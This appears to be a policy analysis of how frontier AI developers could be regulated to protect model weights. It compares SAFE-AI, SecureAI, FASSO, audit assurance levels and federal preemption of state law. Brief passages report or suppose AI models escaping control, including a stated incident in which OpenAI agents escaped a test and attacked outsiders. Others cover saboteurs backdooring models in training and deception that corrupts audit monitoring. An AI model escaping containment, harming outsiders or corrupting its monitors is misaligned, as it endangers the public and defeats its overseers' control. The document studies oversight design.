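A law that gives an AI regulator the right to inspect developers should therefore also specify how often it must inspect them, what each inspection must cover, and where the money will come from. Otherwise the regulator could meet its duty with a few interviews every other year.

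### When government rules fall behind

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) applied to plants with dangerous quantities of certain chemicals. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such sites. The Department of Homeland Security set 18 outcome-based standards. Each plant wrote a plan for meeting them, and officials reviewed the plan and worked with the plant to improve it.

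Outcome-based standards are supposed to stay relevant over time, but plants depended on guidance to interpret them. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 GAO review that found the department hadn't reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. Some plants no longer found the standards relevant to them.

The law authorising the programme expired in 2023, so the department can no longer enforce the programme's rules. Putting every power in one agency under a temporary law creates this risk. The payment card council has many faults, but its standard doesn't need Congress to renew it. An AI regime could guard against a lapse with a permanent statute, or with contracts that keep the same requirements in force if the statute expires.

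The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) authorises cloud services for use by federal agencies. It sets requirements for three levels of impact (low, moderate and high), which is sensible because a provider of harmless public information shouldn't have to meet the same standard as one that stores police records. But the programme struggled to process the growing number of providers, and the delays led some agencies to use services it hadn't authorised.

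FedRAMP already applies to frontier AI, but only to a limited extent. According to Mitch and colleagues, agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through authorised cloud services. The developers can therefore sell to the government without applying FedRAMP's full set of controls to the systems they use to build the models. A thief or saboteur could attack those development systems instead.

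### What changes when the companies are AI developers

There are far fewer frontier developers than organizations in the health sector. An agency with 60 investigators could assign five to each of the 12 companies that METR found had published safety policies. The investigators could visit every developer each year and learn its systems in detail. Mitch and colleagues likewise expect a small industry to allow closer and more tailored oversight.

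That advantage shrinks once the regime includes vendors. A developer may buy data from many firms, each with its own contractors, and an agency that tried to inspect them all could end up in much the same position as the Office for Civil Rights. The agency would have to decide which vendors hold something worth inspecting, or make developers check their own suppliers. Close contact with a few developers is also a risk, because inspectors may come to depend on them for expertise and future jobs.

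AI systems change faster than chemical plants do, so guidance left unchanged for a decade would be almost useless. PCI DSS partly solves this problem. It gives detailed instructions, which work well because the companies it covers all handle similar data, but it lets a company use a different measure if the company can show that it meets the same objective. Developers could likewise follow set rules for storing weights and propose something better when their systems change. The EU's Code of Practice already allows this. Officials who can tell whether an alternative is better or only cheaper would still be hard to find.

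State attackers are a bigger obstacle to borrowing from these industries. The payment card rules mainly protect against people who want money, and a scanner looks for known flaws. A foreign intelligence service might use an unknown flaw or recruit an employee, so a clean scan would be weak evidence that a developer could keep it out. Defence contractors are a closer comparison because states do target them, but the audits of those contractors mostly caught failures of basic security. Those audits support independent checks on whether a developer has reached the lower levels of RAND's scale, but are much less help in deciding whether it has reached SL4 or SL5.

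There is also very little data on losses from AI model theft, partly because a state that steals a model's weights would want to keep the theft secret. Losses in other industries are easier to track. Banks can count stolen cards, and one research firm estimated that 60 million were compromised in the United States in 2018. Health officials can count reported breaches, and blackouts are even more visible.

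Even if every theft came to light, there might be too few to judge a regime by. If there were 12 developers like the one in the worked example, and new rules cut each one's annual risk of having its weights stolen from 3.2% to 1%, the expected number of thefts would fall from 0.38 a year to 0.12. That is a fall from about four thefts a decade to about one, which could easily be luck, and over those ten years the models and the attackers would have changed several times.

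An AI overseer would therefore have to rely on evidence from before a theft, such as the results of attack tests and reports of near misses. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, requires operators to report performance indicators and events that could have compromised security, and sends inspectors to sites with repeated or serious problems. An AI developer could report failed intrusions, unexplained transfers of data and the time it took to notice a simulated attack. It would have a reason to underreport, so inspectors would also need access to the underlying logs.

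## Should one government regulator hold the authority?

Someone must have the right to send inspectors before they can read a developer's logs. Congress could give that right to a single federal regulator, along with the power to set and enforce the rules. Mitch and colleagues describe a hypothetical regime of this kind, which they call SAFE-AI. It is unrelated to the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress.

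They rate SAFE-AI above their other options for the level of security and the likelihood of compliance, and below them for the burden on industry. These ratings are judgements, but the reasoning is straightforward. A statute covers every developer above a threshold, so a careless company can't opt out.

### How SAFE-AI would work

Congress would first pass a law against the theft, misuse and compromise of high-risk general-purpose models. The law would turn CAISI, which now tests models by agreement, into a regulator with its own inspectors. The President would appoint, and the Senate would confirm, a five-member board to oversee major decisions on policy and enforcement. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations.

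Each developer would register its models through a secure portal. It would estimate how many computing operations it used for training, describe the type of model and say where the computing power came from. The number of operations would determine the developer's tier. The board would set the thresholds, and Mitch and colleagues suggest these as an illustration:

| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
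|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | Security plan covering basic rules and defence against states, regular audits, government attack tests, continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Security plan covering basic rules, yearly audit |
| 3 | Fewer than 10²³ | Registration, basic rules, self-certification |

The basic rules would require specific measures, roughly at SL3. Tier 1 developers would also have to achieve set outcomes, such as preventing sophisticated state hackers from copying or altering the weights. Mitch and colleagues aim these outcomes at SL3 and SL4, so even their strictest requirements don't reach SL5.

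The bottom tier looks like a mistake. The leading developers had reached only about SL3 by spring 2026, and a university group with a small general-purpose model could hardly match them. Congress could drop this tier or give it much lighter rules without losing much, because few thieves would want those weights.

A Tier 1 developer would next look for weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staffing and supply chain, and write a plan to address them. Once the regulator had approved the plan, inspectors would visit, interview engineers and executives, and compare what they saw with the plan. Attack teams from the NSA or CISA would test the defences and report to the regulator. Employees could report violations confidentially, with legal protection against retaliation.

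The developer would have 72 hours from discovery to report a serious incident, such as unauthorised access or the removal of data. Unlike California's law, SAFE-AI would require it to report a theft even if no one was killed or injured. The developer would also submit the results of regular vulnerability scans and, every quarter, a summary of failed intrusions and how quickly its staff noticed them.

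### What a violation would cost

A developer that failed an inspection would normally get a corrective plan with deadlines, for example 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. If it fixed everything in time, it would pay no fine. Otherwise the regulator could fine it $100,000 to $500,000 for a moderate violation, such as late reporting, and up to $10 million for repeatedly failing to put core controls in place. For a critical violation, such as a systemic security failure, the fine would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day.

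After d days, a critical violation would therefore cost, in millions of dollars,

10 + 5d

A violation left open for 60 days would cost $310 million. But Mitch and colleagues also suggest capping a company's total fines at a fixed share of its annual revenue, such as 2%. A developer earning $1 billion a year would reach its $20 million cap after two days and pay nothing more for the other 58. A developer earning $40 billion a year wouldn't reach its $800 million cap until day 158, so it would pay the full $310 million, which is less than three days' revenue.

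So the fine stops growing almost at once for the smaller company, and the larger one can easily afford it. The regulator would have to rely mainly on its power to suspend a developer's training or deployment until the developer fixed the problem. The larger company earns about $110 million a day, so a suspension that stopped all its sales would cost it 22 times as much per day as the fine.

The regulator might hesitate to suspend a developer's service, because customers who had done nothing wrong would lose access. It could start by halting only new training runs, which would hurt a developer racing its competitors without cutting off customers. But suspending the service doesn't itself protect the model's weights, which a spy can still copy.

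The corrective plan would also let the developer in the earlier worked example underspend on security until an inspector caught it, then fix the problem within 30 days and pay no fine. Until then, the developer would save money while the public bore the extra risk. The frequency of inspections would therefore matter more than the size of the fine, except for developers that refuse to make repairs.

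### The vendors fall outside every tier

SAFE-AI sorts developers into tiers by how many operations they use to train models. Labelling firms that train no models and companies that only rent out data centres fall into no tier, so the regulator couldn't inspect them in their own right or put them on corrective plans.

The regulator would reach vendors only through the developer, whose plan has to consider "supply chain dependencies". If a labelling firm let its contractors share passwords, the regulator could tell the developer that its plan was inadequate. The developer would then have to either persuade the firm to change or find another.

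The regulator would at least learn from the registration forms which data centres several developers share. It would know where a single break-in could expose several companies' weights, but it would have no authority over the owners of those data centres.

### Which agency?

Mitch and colleagues suggest that CAISI, CISA or the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the federal cloud programme, could lead a security regime. They include the NSA only as a tester. Other proposals would create a new agency.

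| Body | Power over developers today | Main expertise | Independence | Conflict of role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None; it tests by agreement | What models can do | Part of the Commerce Department | Commerce also promotes American business |
| CISA | No general power | Defending networks | Part of the Department of Homeland Security | Companies may tell a helper less once it can fine them |
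| NSA | No general power | How states steal secrets | Part of the Defense Department, and works mostly in secret | It breaks into foreign systems, and its parent department buys AI |
| GSA | Only over cloud services sold to agencies | Assessing suppliers | Part of the executive branch | It wants agencies to be able to buy the products it judges |
| New agency | Whatever Congress grants | None at first | Could have a board with fixed terms | None at first |

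CAISI is the easiest choice because it already works with the developers. But testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a different job from testing whether an engineer can steal the weights, so CAISI would have to borrow or hire most of its security inspectors. SAFE-AI sensibly proposes that it borrow red-teamers from the NSA and CISA.

The Commerce Department's handling of chip exports raises doubts about its independence. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, until lawyers for Nvidia, its chip supplier, contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Nobody has proved that they did, and the department says it followed proper procedure. But a department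 that both promotes and polices an industry will keep facing doubts about its independence.

The NSA knows the most about the attackers who matter above SL3. However, it collects flaws in other people's software and has a reason to keep some of them to itself, and its secrecy would make it hard to hold to account as an inspector. It seems better suited to testing defences than to setting rules or punishing companies.

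A new agency could avoid these conflicts but would take years to staff. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several proposals for one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan is the most detailed of these. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a National AI Charter Authority would license AI companies much as the government licenses national banks. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress. Charters would last ten years, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

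Her plan would also stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. That might help competition but complicate security. A developer that now trains in its own data centres would have to hand its weights to a separate company, which adds another set of staff and another contract. The authority could make up for this by licensing the infrastructure companies too, but the plan doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear whether they would need a licence.

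Congressional politics may decide which agency gets the authority before anyone weighs the options. Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. A committee that oversees the Commerce Department would naturally prefer a regulator in that department.

### What advocates and developers want

ARI's proposals come closest to a permanent central supervisor. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers should inform the rules but not write them, and that the government must keep the final power to enforce them. ARI's later blueprint distinguishes whether a developer follows its published framework from whether that framework is good enough. Only the government would judge whether it is good enough.

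A standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine each developer's practices. Each review could strengthen the minimum standards but never weaken them. If those standards had covered sophisticated insiders, Anthropic couldn't have excluded such insiders from its own security standard days before applying it.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants either CAISI or a government-licensed private verifier to decide whether each frontier model is safe to release. He would raise CAISI's budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million under either arrangement.

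OpenAI published its own blueprint in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews its provisions. The blueprint would require developers to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders and to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the security of frontier models. CAISI would also have to test the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block their release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that this mandatory test is closer to advice.

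Anthropic has proposed letting the government block AI models under strict conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft that the company shared with members of Congress. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Anthropic, which lost two products overnight in June, has an obvious interest in requiring the department to go to court, though the requirement may still be a good one.

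| Proposal | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Role of model theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | The regulator, with NSA or CISA testers | The regulator, for repeated or severe security violations | One of the main concerns |
| ARI | The government, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Senior officials, subject to a court | Not a listed risk |
| Sexton | CAISI or licensed verifiers | Depends on the design | Not a focus |
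| OpenAI | CAISI and certified assessors | Nobody | Duty to protect unreleased weights |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | A judge, at Commerce's request | Perhaps a ground for blocking, as an escape from control |

Of these, only SAFE-AI is mainly about security. The others would mostly create an office that tests models, and it would hire people who are good at that. If Congress added protecting weights to the office's duties, the office could easily end up with legal power over security but no staff who knew how to use it.

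### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these proposals use training compute to decide whom to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should instead cover large AI companies, whichever models they are building.

They argue partly that the number of operations used to train a model has become a poor measure of its capability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power after a user asked a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

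The operations are also hard to count. Developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and it isn't obvious whether those operations count toward the total. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on training a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ on generating its data. Under SAFE-AI, the developer would be in Tier 1 if both counted and in Tier 2 if only the training did, and its lawyers would argue for Tier 2.

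The other argument matters more here because many security failures don't involve any particular model, so rules about a model's properties wouldn't cover them. For example, a foreign state might steal an algorithmic secret and build powerful models of its own, or a developer might hire a saboteur because it vetted its staff badly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. Regulators can track spending more easily than the details of training runs, and the threshold would exempt start-ups.

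Regulating the company rather than each model suits security well, because I/O limits, staff vetting and locked server rooms are all company-level measures. SAFE-AI already does this in part. It sets a developer's tier by training compute, but the developer's security plan covers its staff and buildings as well as its models.

A spending threshold also has gaps. A developer that matched the frontier on $300 million a year would escape the rules, though its weights would be just as useful to a thief. The law could cover any developer that crosses either the compute or the spending threshold. ARI would require both, which keeps the regime small but exempts more companies.

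Neither threshold covers a data centre company that rents capacity to AI developers, because it can hold several developers' weights without spending anything on AI research. To regulate such a company directly, a law would have to cover companies that hold model weights as well as those that build models.

### Can a regulator keep up?

Sexton supports mandatory vetting but points out that frontier models come out every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. Writing definitions can also be slow. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. SAFE-AI depends on technical standards for AI security that didn't exist when Mitch and colleagues proposed it.

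Delay does the most harm when a regulator has to approve each model before release. If 12 developers each released six models a year and each review took 30 days, about six reviews would be under way at any time, and a staff shortage would delay releases. Inspecting each developer's security once a year would take 12 inspections, and no release would have to wait for one. This is a good reason to keep security oversight separate from release testing, even if one agency does both.

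Some rules can also be updated more slowly than others. Multifactor login will still be sensible in five years, so a slow process can work for basic rules. Rules for defending against state attackers would go out of date much sooner, so SAFE-AI sets only the outcomes those defenses must achieve.

OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer proceed if the regulator missed a deadline. This would make the test least effective when the regulator was most overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which seems fairer to the public and still gives the developer an end date.

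### Who would the regulator listen to?

A regulator would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it regulates, and some would later return to better-paid jobs in industry. Khan also worries that if CAISI develops its tests with developers and relies on their data, a neutral law could rest on standards that industry shaped.

Large developers may also welcome rules that a start-up about to cross the threshold would struggle to afford.

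ARI proposes restricting staff moves between the regulator and the companies, and rotating examination teams. Khan recommends publishing the methods and leaving their final wording to the public body. These measures would help, but the pay gap would remain, and even $100 million a year is a small budget for an office competing with OpenAI for staff.

Keeping industry at a distance also has a drawback. Mitch and colleagues warn that developers with no say in the rules may do the minimum and treat security as a checklist. Industry can also capture private overseers. Private scanning firms certified a fake shop full of security holes, and the shop had chosen those firms itself. A single regulator at least gives Congress and journalists one body to scrutinize.

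### The next Fable 5 order

A president can more easily misuse the power to stop models if one office holds it. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic shows how this could happen. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way after a similar phone call, or whether the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon.

The evidence for favouritism is thin. Sexton bases his claim that the two models had similar capabilities on a comparison of their coding skills. ARI notes that officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. But the administration never explained its decision, so outsiders can't rule favouritism out.

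The government used the power without a regulator, so refusing to create one wouldn't solve the problem. A statute could limit the power by setting when officials may use it and who reviews them. SAFE-AI's board would offer some protection, because five people would have to answer for a major decision. However, the President would appoint all five, and Mitch and colleagues don't propose fixed terms or protection from dismissal.

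Courts would be a stronger check. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. Under that rule, the order of 12 June would have expired on 15 June without such a request, but the restrictions lasted until the end of the month. Anthropic's draft would require officials to persuade a judge before an order took effect.

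For security, it seems better to let an official act first and go to court within 72 hours. If a foreign service is copying a developer's weights, or a model is breaking out of a test, an official who has to prepare a court case first may act too late. A wrongful three-day suspension would cost a developer money, but nobody can take back stolen weights.

### All the secrets in one office

SAFE-AI's regulator would hold every frontier developer's security plans, vulnerability scans and attack test results. A spy who broke in would learn each developer's weaknesses. The theft of 21 million people's background investigation records showed that the government can fail to protect a collection like this.

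The regulator could reduce the danger by leaving most of the material with the developers, where inspectors would read it and take away only their conclusions. This would make companies harder to compare, but ordinary reports on how quickly staff noticed an intrusion would still allow some comparison.

A badly chosen rule could also give every developer the same flaw. Outcome-based rules lower this risk, because companies would meet them in different ways.

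The regulator could also run out of money or legal authority, as the overseers of health records and chemical plants did. CAISI's $15 million budget comes to $1.25 million for each of the 12 companies with published safety policies, and CAISI has other work to do. The law proposed in ARI's blueprint would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The deadline would force Congress to reconsider rules that may have aged badly, but it would also risk the kind of lapse that ended the chemical programme. Congress could require such a review without letting the whole law lapse.

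### What would happen to state law?

State laws could serve as a backup if the federal regulator failed, provided that Congress left them in place. Whether Congress should do so is perhaps the most contested part of the federal debate.

The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, changed course on 19 November. Under her new outline, federal law would set a minimum standard, and states could keep more protective laws. According to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

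The three areas cover audits and reports but not security measures, so under the original wording a state might have been able to require a locked server room but not an audit of the lock.

Technology companies want one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said some state online safety laws conflict, requiring companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data needed to do it. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate has little bearing on security rules for a dozen developers.

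The patchwork argument is weaker for security than for consumer products, because a developer can offer different services in Utah and New York but guards one set of weights. If one state requires SL3 and another SL2, the developer can satisfy both by meeting SL3. Incident reporting is a better argument for a single system. A developer that has just discovered an intruder shouldn't have to describe the same weakness to several state offices by different deadlines, especially since each additional copy of the report could be stolen.

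If federal law sets only a floor, someone must judge whether a state's law protects more. Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is shorter than 15 days. The comparison is much harder if federal law requires hardware limits on data leaving the weight store while a state requires deeper vetting of staff. ARI proposes that a company that meets a federal rule should be treated as having met the state rule, but only if both cover the same conduct and the federal rule is at least as protective. This avoids ranking whole laws, though courts would still have to compare individual rules.

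The administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and the FTC proposed a policy statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes EPIC's objection that neither a president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws.

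The timing of preemption may matter as much as its wording. Khan warns that Congress could cancel state laws while the federal regulator was still hiring staff and writing definitions. The bipartisan draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the federal definitions took as long as those for cyber incidents, the three years would end before the regulator could begin enforcement. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state requirement in force until a federal requirement on the same subject takes effect.

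## Can authority be spread across buyers, industry bodies and independent auditors?

A slow start by a federal regulator would matter less if other bodies already held some authority. The government can set conditions as a customer, developers can certify each other through an industry body, and independent auditors can check what companies claim. But each works only if a developer would lose something by refusing.

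### The government as a customer

Mitch and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheme called SecureAI, under which federal agencies could use a frontier model only if its developer had passed a security assessment. The White House budget office would set the policy, and a new AI branch of FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme, would write the detailed requirements. The developer would choose from a list of accredited assessors, and the branch would decide whether to authorise the developer. Authorisation would last for a set period, such as two years, with a reassessment after any major change to the model. If the developer left a problem unfixed, the branch could bar it from new federal work or withdraw the authorisation.

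FedRAMP covers the cloud service on which a model runs but does not apply its full controls where the developer trains the model, a loophole that SecureAI would close. If a saboteur plants a backdoor during training and the developer then copies the finished model into the authorised cloud, the agency gets a model with a backdoor even though the cloud's logins, encryption and monitoring all work as intended.

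How much security SecureAI required would depend on what an agency wanted to do with the model:

| Tier | Example of use | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Analysing personnel records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Analysing data on law enforcement or critical infrastructure | SL4 |
| High | Analysing Top Secret intelligence, informing military decisions | SL5 |

The upper tiers would cause problems immediately. The leading developers had reached only about SL3 by spring 2026, and reaching SL5 takes an estimated five years or more. If the government applied the table strictly, intelligence agencies would have no frontier models for years. The government would probably grant exemptions instead, and developers would learn that a buyer that badly needs the product can't insist on its own rules. A published timetable, with SL3 required now and SL4 by a fixed date, would be easier to enforce.

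RAND's levels also fit SecureAI's purpose poorly. They measure how hard it is to copy a model's weights, but SecureAI is mainly meant to stop people from tampering with models the government relies on. A developer could follow SL4's suggestion to limit the flow of data out of its weight store and still train on poisoned data. Mitch and colleagues would also draw on federal technical standards for AI security, which didn't exist when they wrote.

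A developer that refused would lose its federal sales, and how much that matters depends on their size. In the earlier worked example, the level of security that was best for society left the developer $94 million worse off. If the developer keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, it would need about $313 million of federal sales to make the extra security worthwhile. A developer with $50 million of federal sales would do better to give them up.

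Customers have no power over a developer that doesn't prioritise releasing products at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions one such company, Safe Superintelligence. Its weights could still be as useful to a thief as any other developer's.

The main attraction of SecureAI is that the White House could start it quickly, under existing purchasing rules and without waiting for Congress. A later administration could presumably end it just as easily.

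### An industry body that certifies its members

The second scheme, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO), is also hypothetical. Developers would run it with outside security experts, and government officials could attend but not vote. One committee would write the standards and another would accredit auditors. Each member would register its models and undergo an audit, and a third committee would use the results to decide whether to certify it. A separate panel would settle disputes. Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to be bound by the rules. A member that failed to fix a problem could lose its certificate, and FASSO could publish the reasons.

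Developers know which measures work on their own systems and which only look strict. Mitch and colleagues point out that a more difficult control doesn't always produce better security, so an expert body might get more protection for the same money. It could also update its rules faster than an agency, and members might take the rules more seriously if they helped write them.

FASSO would also give companies a legally safer way to share what they learn. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who exchange technical information directly risk breaking antitrust law, and that an intermediary could handle the exchange for them.

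Mitch and colleagues nevertheless doubt that FASSO could enforce its standards without government-authorised powers. FASSO would have neither the legal backing of the electricity grid's industry body nor the card brands' power to stop a shop from taking cards.

FASSO would have to rely on reputation, since its only real penalty would be public criticism of members that fail to meet its standards. The prospect of that criticism gives a developer with weak security a reason never to join. FASSO could attract that developer by setting easier standards, but this would make the certificate worth less. The certificate's value also depends on how many developers hold one. If only four of 12 did, customers would see nothing unusual in a company without one, but if 11 did, customers would expect the twelfth to explain why it had none. The first few members would therefore bear the costs of joining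 before the certificate was worth much.

Customers could make a certificate more valuable by refusing to buy from uncertified developers, and insurers could do so by refusing to cover them or charging them more. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that insurers have begun to exclude harms from AI or sell separate policies for them, but that many existing policies are ambiguous. A developer that thinks its ordinary policy already covers AI has little reason to seek a certificate for a discount. The paper therefore recommends that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude these harms.

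The closest existing bodies are the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and the Coalition for Secure AI. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues described both as early efforts that promoted secure development practices and technical benchmarks. They thought either could grow into something like FASSO, but found no industry body working at the necessary scale.

### How RAND rates the options

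Mitch and colleagues compare SecureAI and FASSO to SAFE-AI, their proposal for a single regulator, and to self-regulation with government help, such as shared intelligence.

| Approach | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | How well it spares industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

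These grades are judgements drawn from case studies and interviews, and nobody has tried any of the three schemes. The grades for security and compliance are identical in every row, so the table is closer to two criteria than three: how strongly an approach compels developers, and how much it burdens them. The burden is also uncertain. FASSO gets the best grade for low burden on industry in this comparison, but its burden is rated "moderate" in a more detailed comparison in the same study.

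The biggest omission is co-regulation. None of the four approaches uses this model, although it governs the electricity grid, which was one of the case studies. If a federal agency backed FASSO, it might keep the industry's expertise and avoid the dilemma about membership, so FASSO's medium-low grades don't show that industry bodies are a poor choice in general.

### What an audit can establish

SecureAI and FASSO both depend on outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* examines what those auditors would need to see before anyone should believe them, and proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are the paper's own rough guesses.

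| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's workings, logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
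| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Completely new ways to cheat |

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as already achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if investment began soon.

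An assurance level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whereas a RAND security level measures how good the defences are. If a developer has SL2 security and an AAL-3 audit, outsiders can be fairly sure that its security is mediocre. If another claims SL4 and has an AAL-1 audit, its security may be excellent, but the auditor has mostly relied on what the developer said.

AAL-2 should catch failures of basic controls, such as the missing multifactor authentication that the Pentagon's auditors found at defence contractors. Theft is harder to rule out because, as the paper points out, someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick and leave almost no trace for an auditor who arrives months later. At higher assurance levels, the paper calls for automatic records that nobody can alter undetected, rewards for staff who report concealment, and audit conclusions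 that expire when the system changes.

Few people could do this work. The paper estimates that the specialised evaluation groups employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI. Conventional security auditors are much more numerous, but they have less experience with AI-specific risks such as poisoned training data. Several of the paper's authors work for groups that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these groups would gain from more demand for audits.

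### Auditing against what?

Auditors, however competent, need standards to judge a company against. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds few substantive standards in existing regulations, which generally require a developer to have a security policy without specifying how good it must be. The auditors it proposes would also consult industry best practice, but frontier AI has no agreed, sufficiently detailed criteria.

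Auditors check many companies against promises the companies made themselves. A law that required audits but set no standard would therefore be easier to meet for a company with vague promises, such as xAI, than for one with detailed promises, such as Amazon.

The paper mentions proposals for governments to set a tolerable level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it, but it doesn't choose a solution. RAND's lower security levels look like a reasonable place to start. Experts largely agree on SL1 and SL2, so a government could adopt them and auditors could check them now. At SL4, experts disagree about which measures work, so two competent auditors might reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

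Someone must also check the auditors. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar non-profit body for AI, with government-approved standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could also check an audit's result by having a second team repeat the work with the same access. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with developers for staff.

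Such a body would punish a bad auditor, but not a developer whose security a good auditor had found to be bad. The paper leaves punishing developers mainly to customers, insurers and, eventually, regulation.

### Private overseers with a government licence

Ball, who also co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, proposes that a government commission license several private overseers, much like the certifiers in California's original SB 813. Each overseer would write its own standards and audit its clients once a year. Developers could choose an overseer or stay out, but certification would protect them from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

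The proposal depends on companies valuing that legal protection. Ball argues that without it, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first real standards case by case, with unpredictable results. By his account, only about half of the money that American courts award in such cases reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. He adds that telephone and electricity companies are mostly protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their services. If courts rarely found developers liable, though, few companies would pay for the protection.

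The overseers would certify security as well as safety, but the liability protection developers get in return would cover only misuse. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and attacked outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. That seems right, because it keeps developers under pressure to contain their models.

It is less clear whether the protection would cover theft, because a court would have to decide whether someone running stolen weights counts as a user whose misuse is covered. In the worked example, a developer that had to pay for harm to outsiders would spend $190 million on security instead of $53 million, even without a regulator. If the protection covered harm by thieves, this incentive would disappear, leaving only the overseer's standards and the rule that grossly negligent developers lose their protection. A legislature that adopted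 Ball's plan should therefore exclude harm done with stolen models from the protection.

If overseers compete for clients, developers may choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, Ball proposes that the commission be able to revoke the licence of an overseer that ignores violations, which would end legal protection for all its clients. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid an overseer with careless clients.

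Revoking a lax overseer's licence works best when only a few developers use that overseer. If ten of the 12 had chosen it, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare. Developers might even feel safer choosing an overseer that many others use. Capping each overseer's market share would help, but it would also stop a better overseer from growing.

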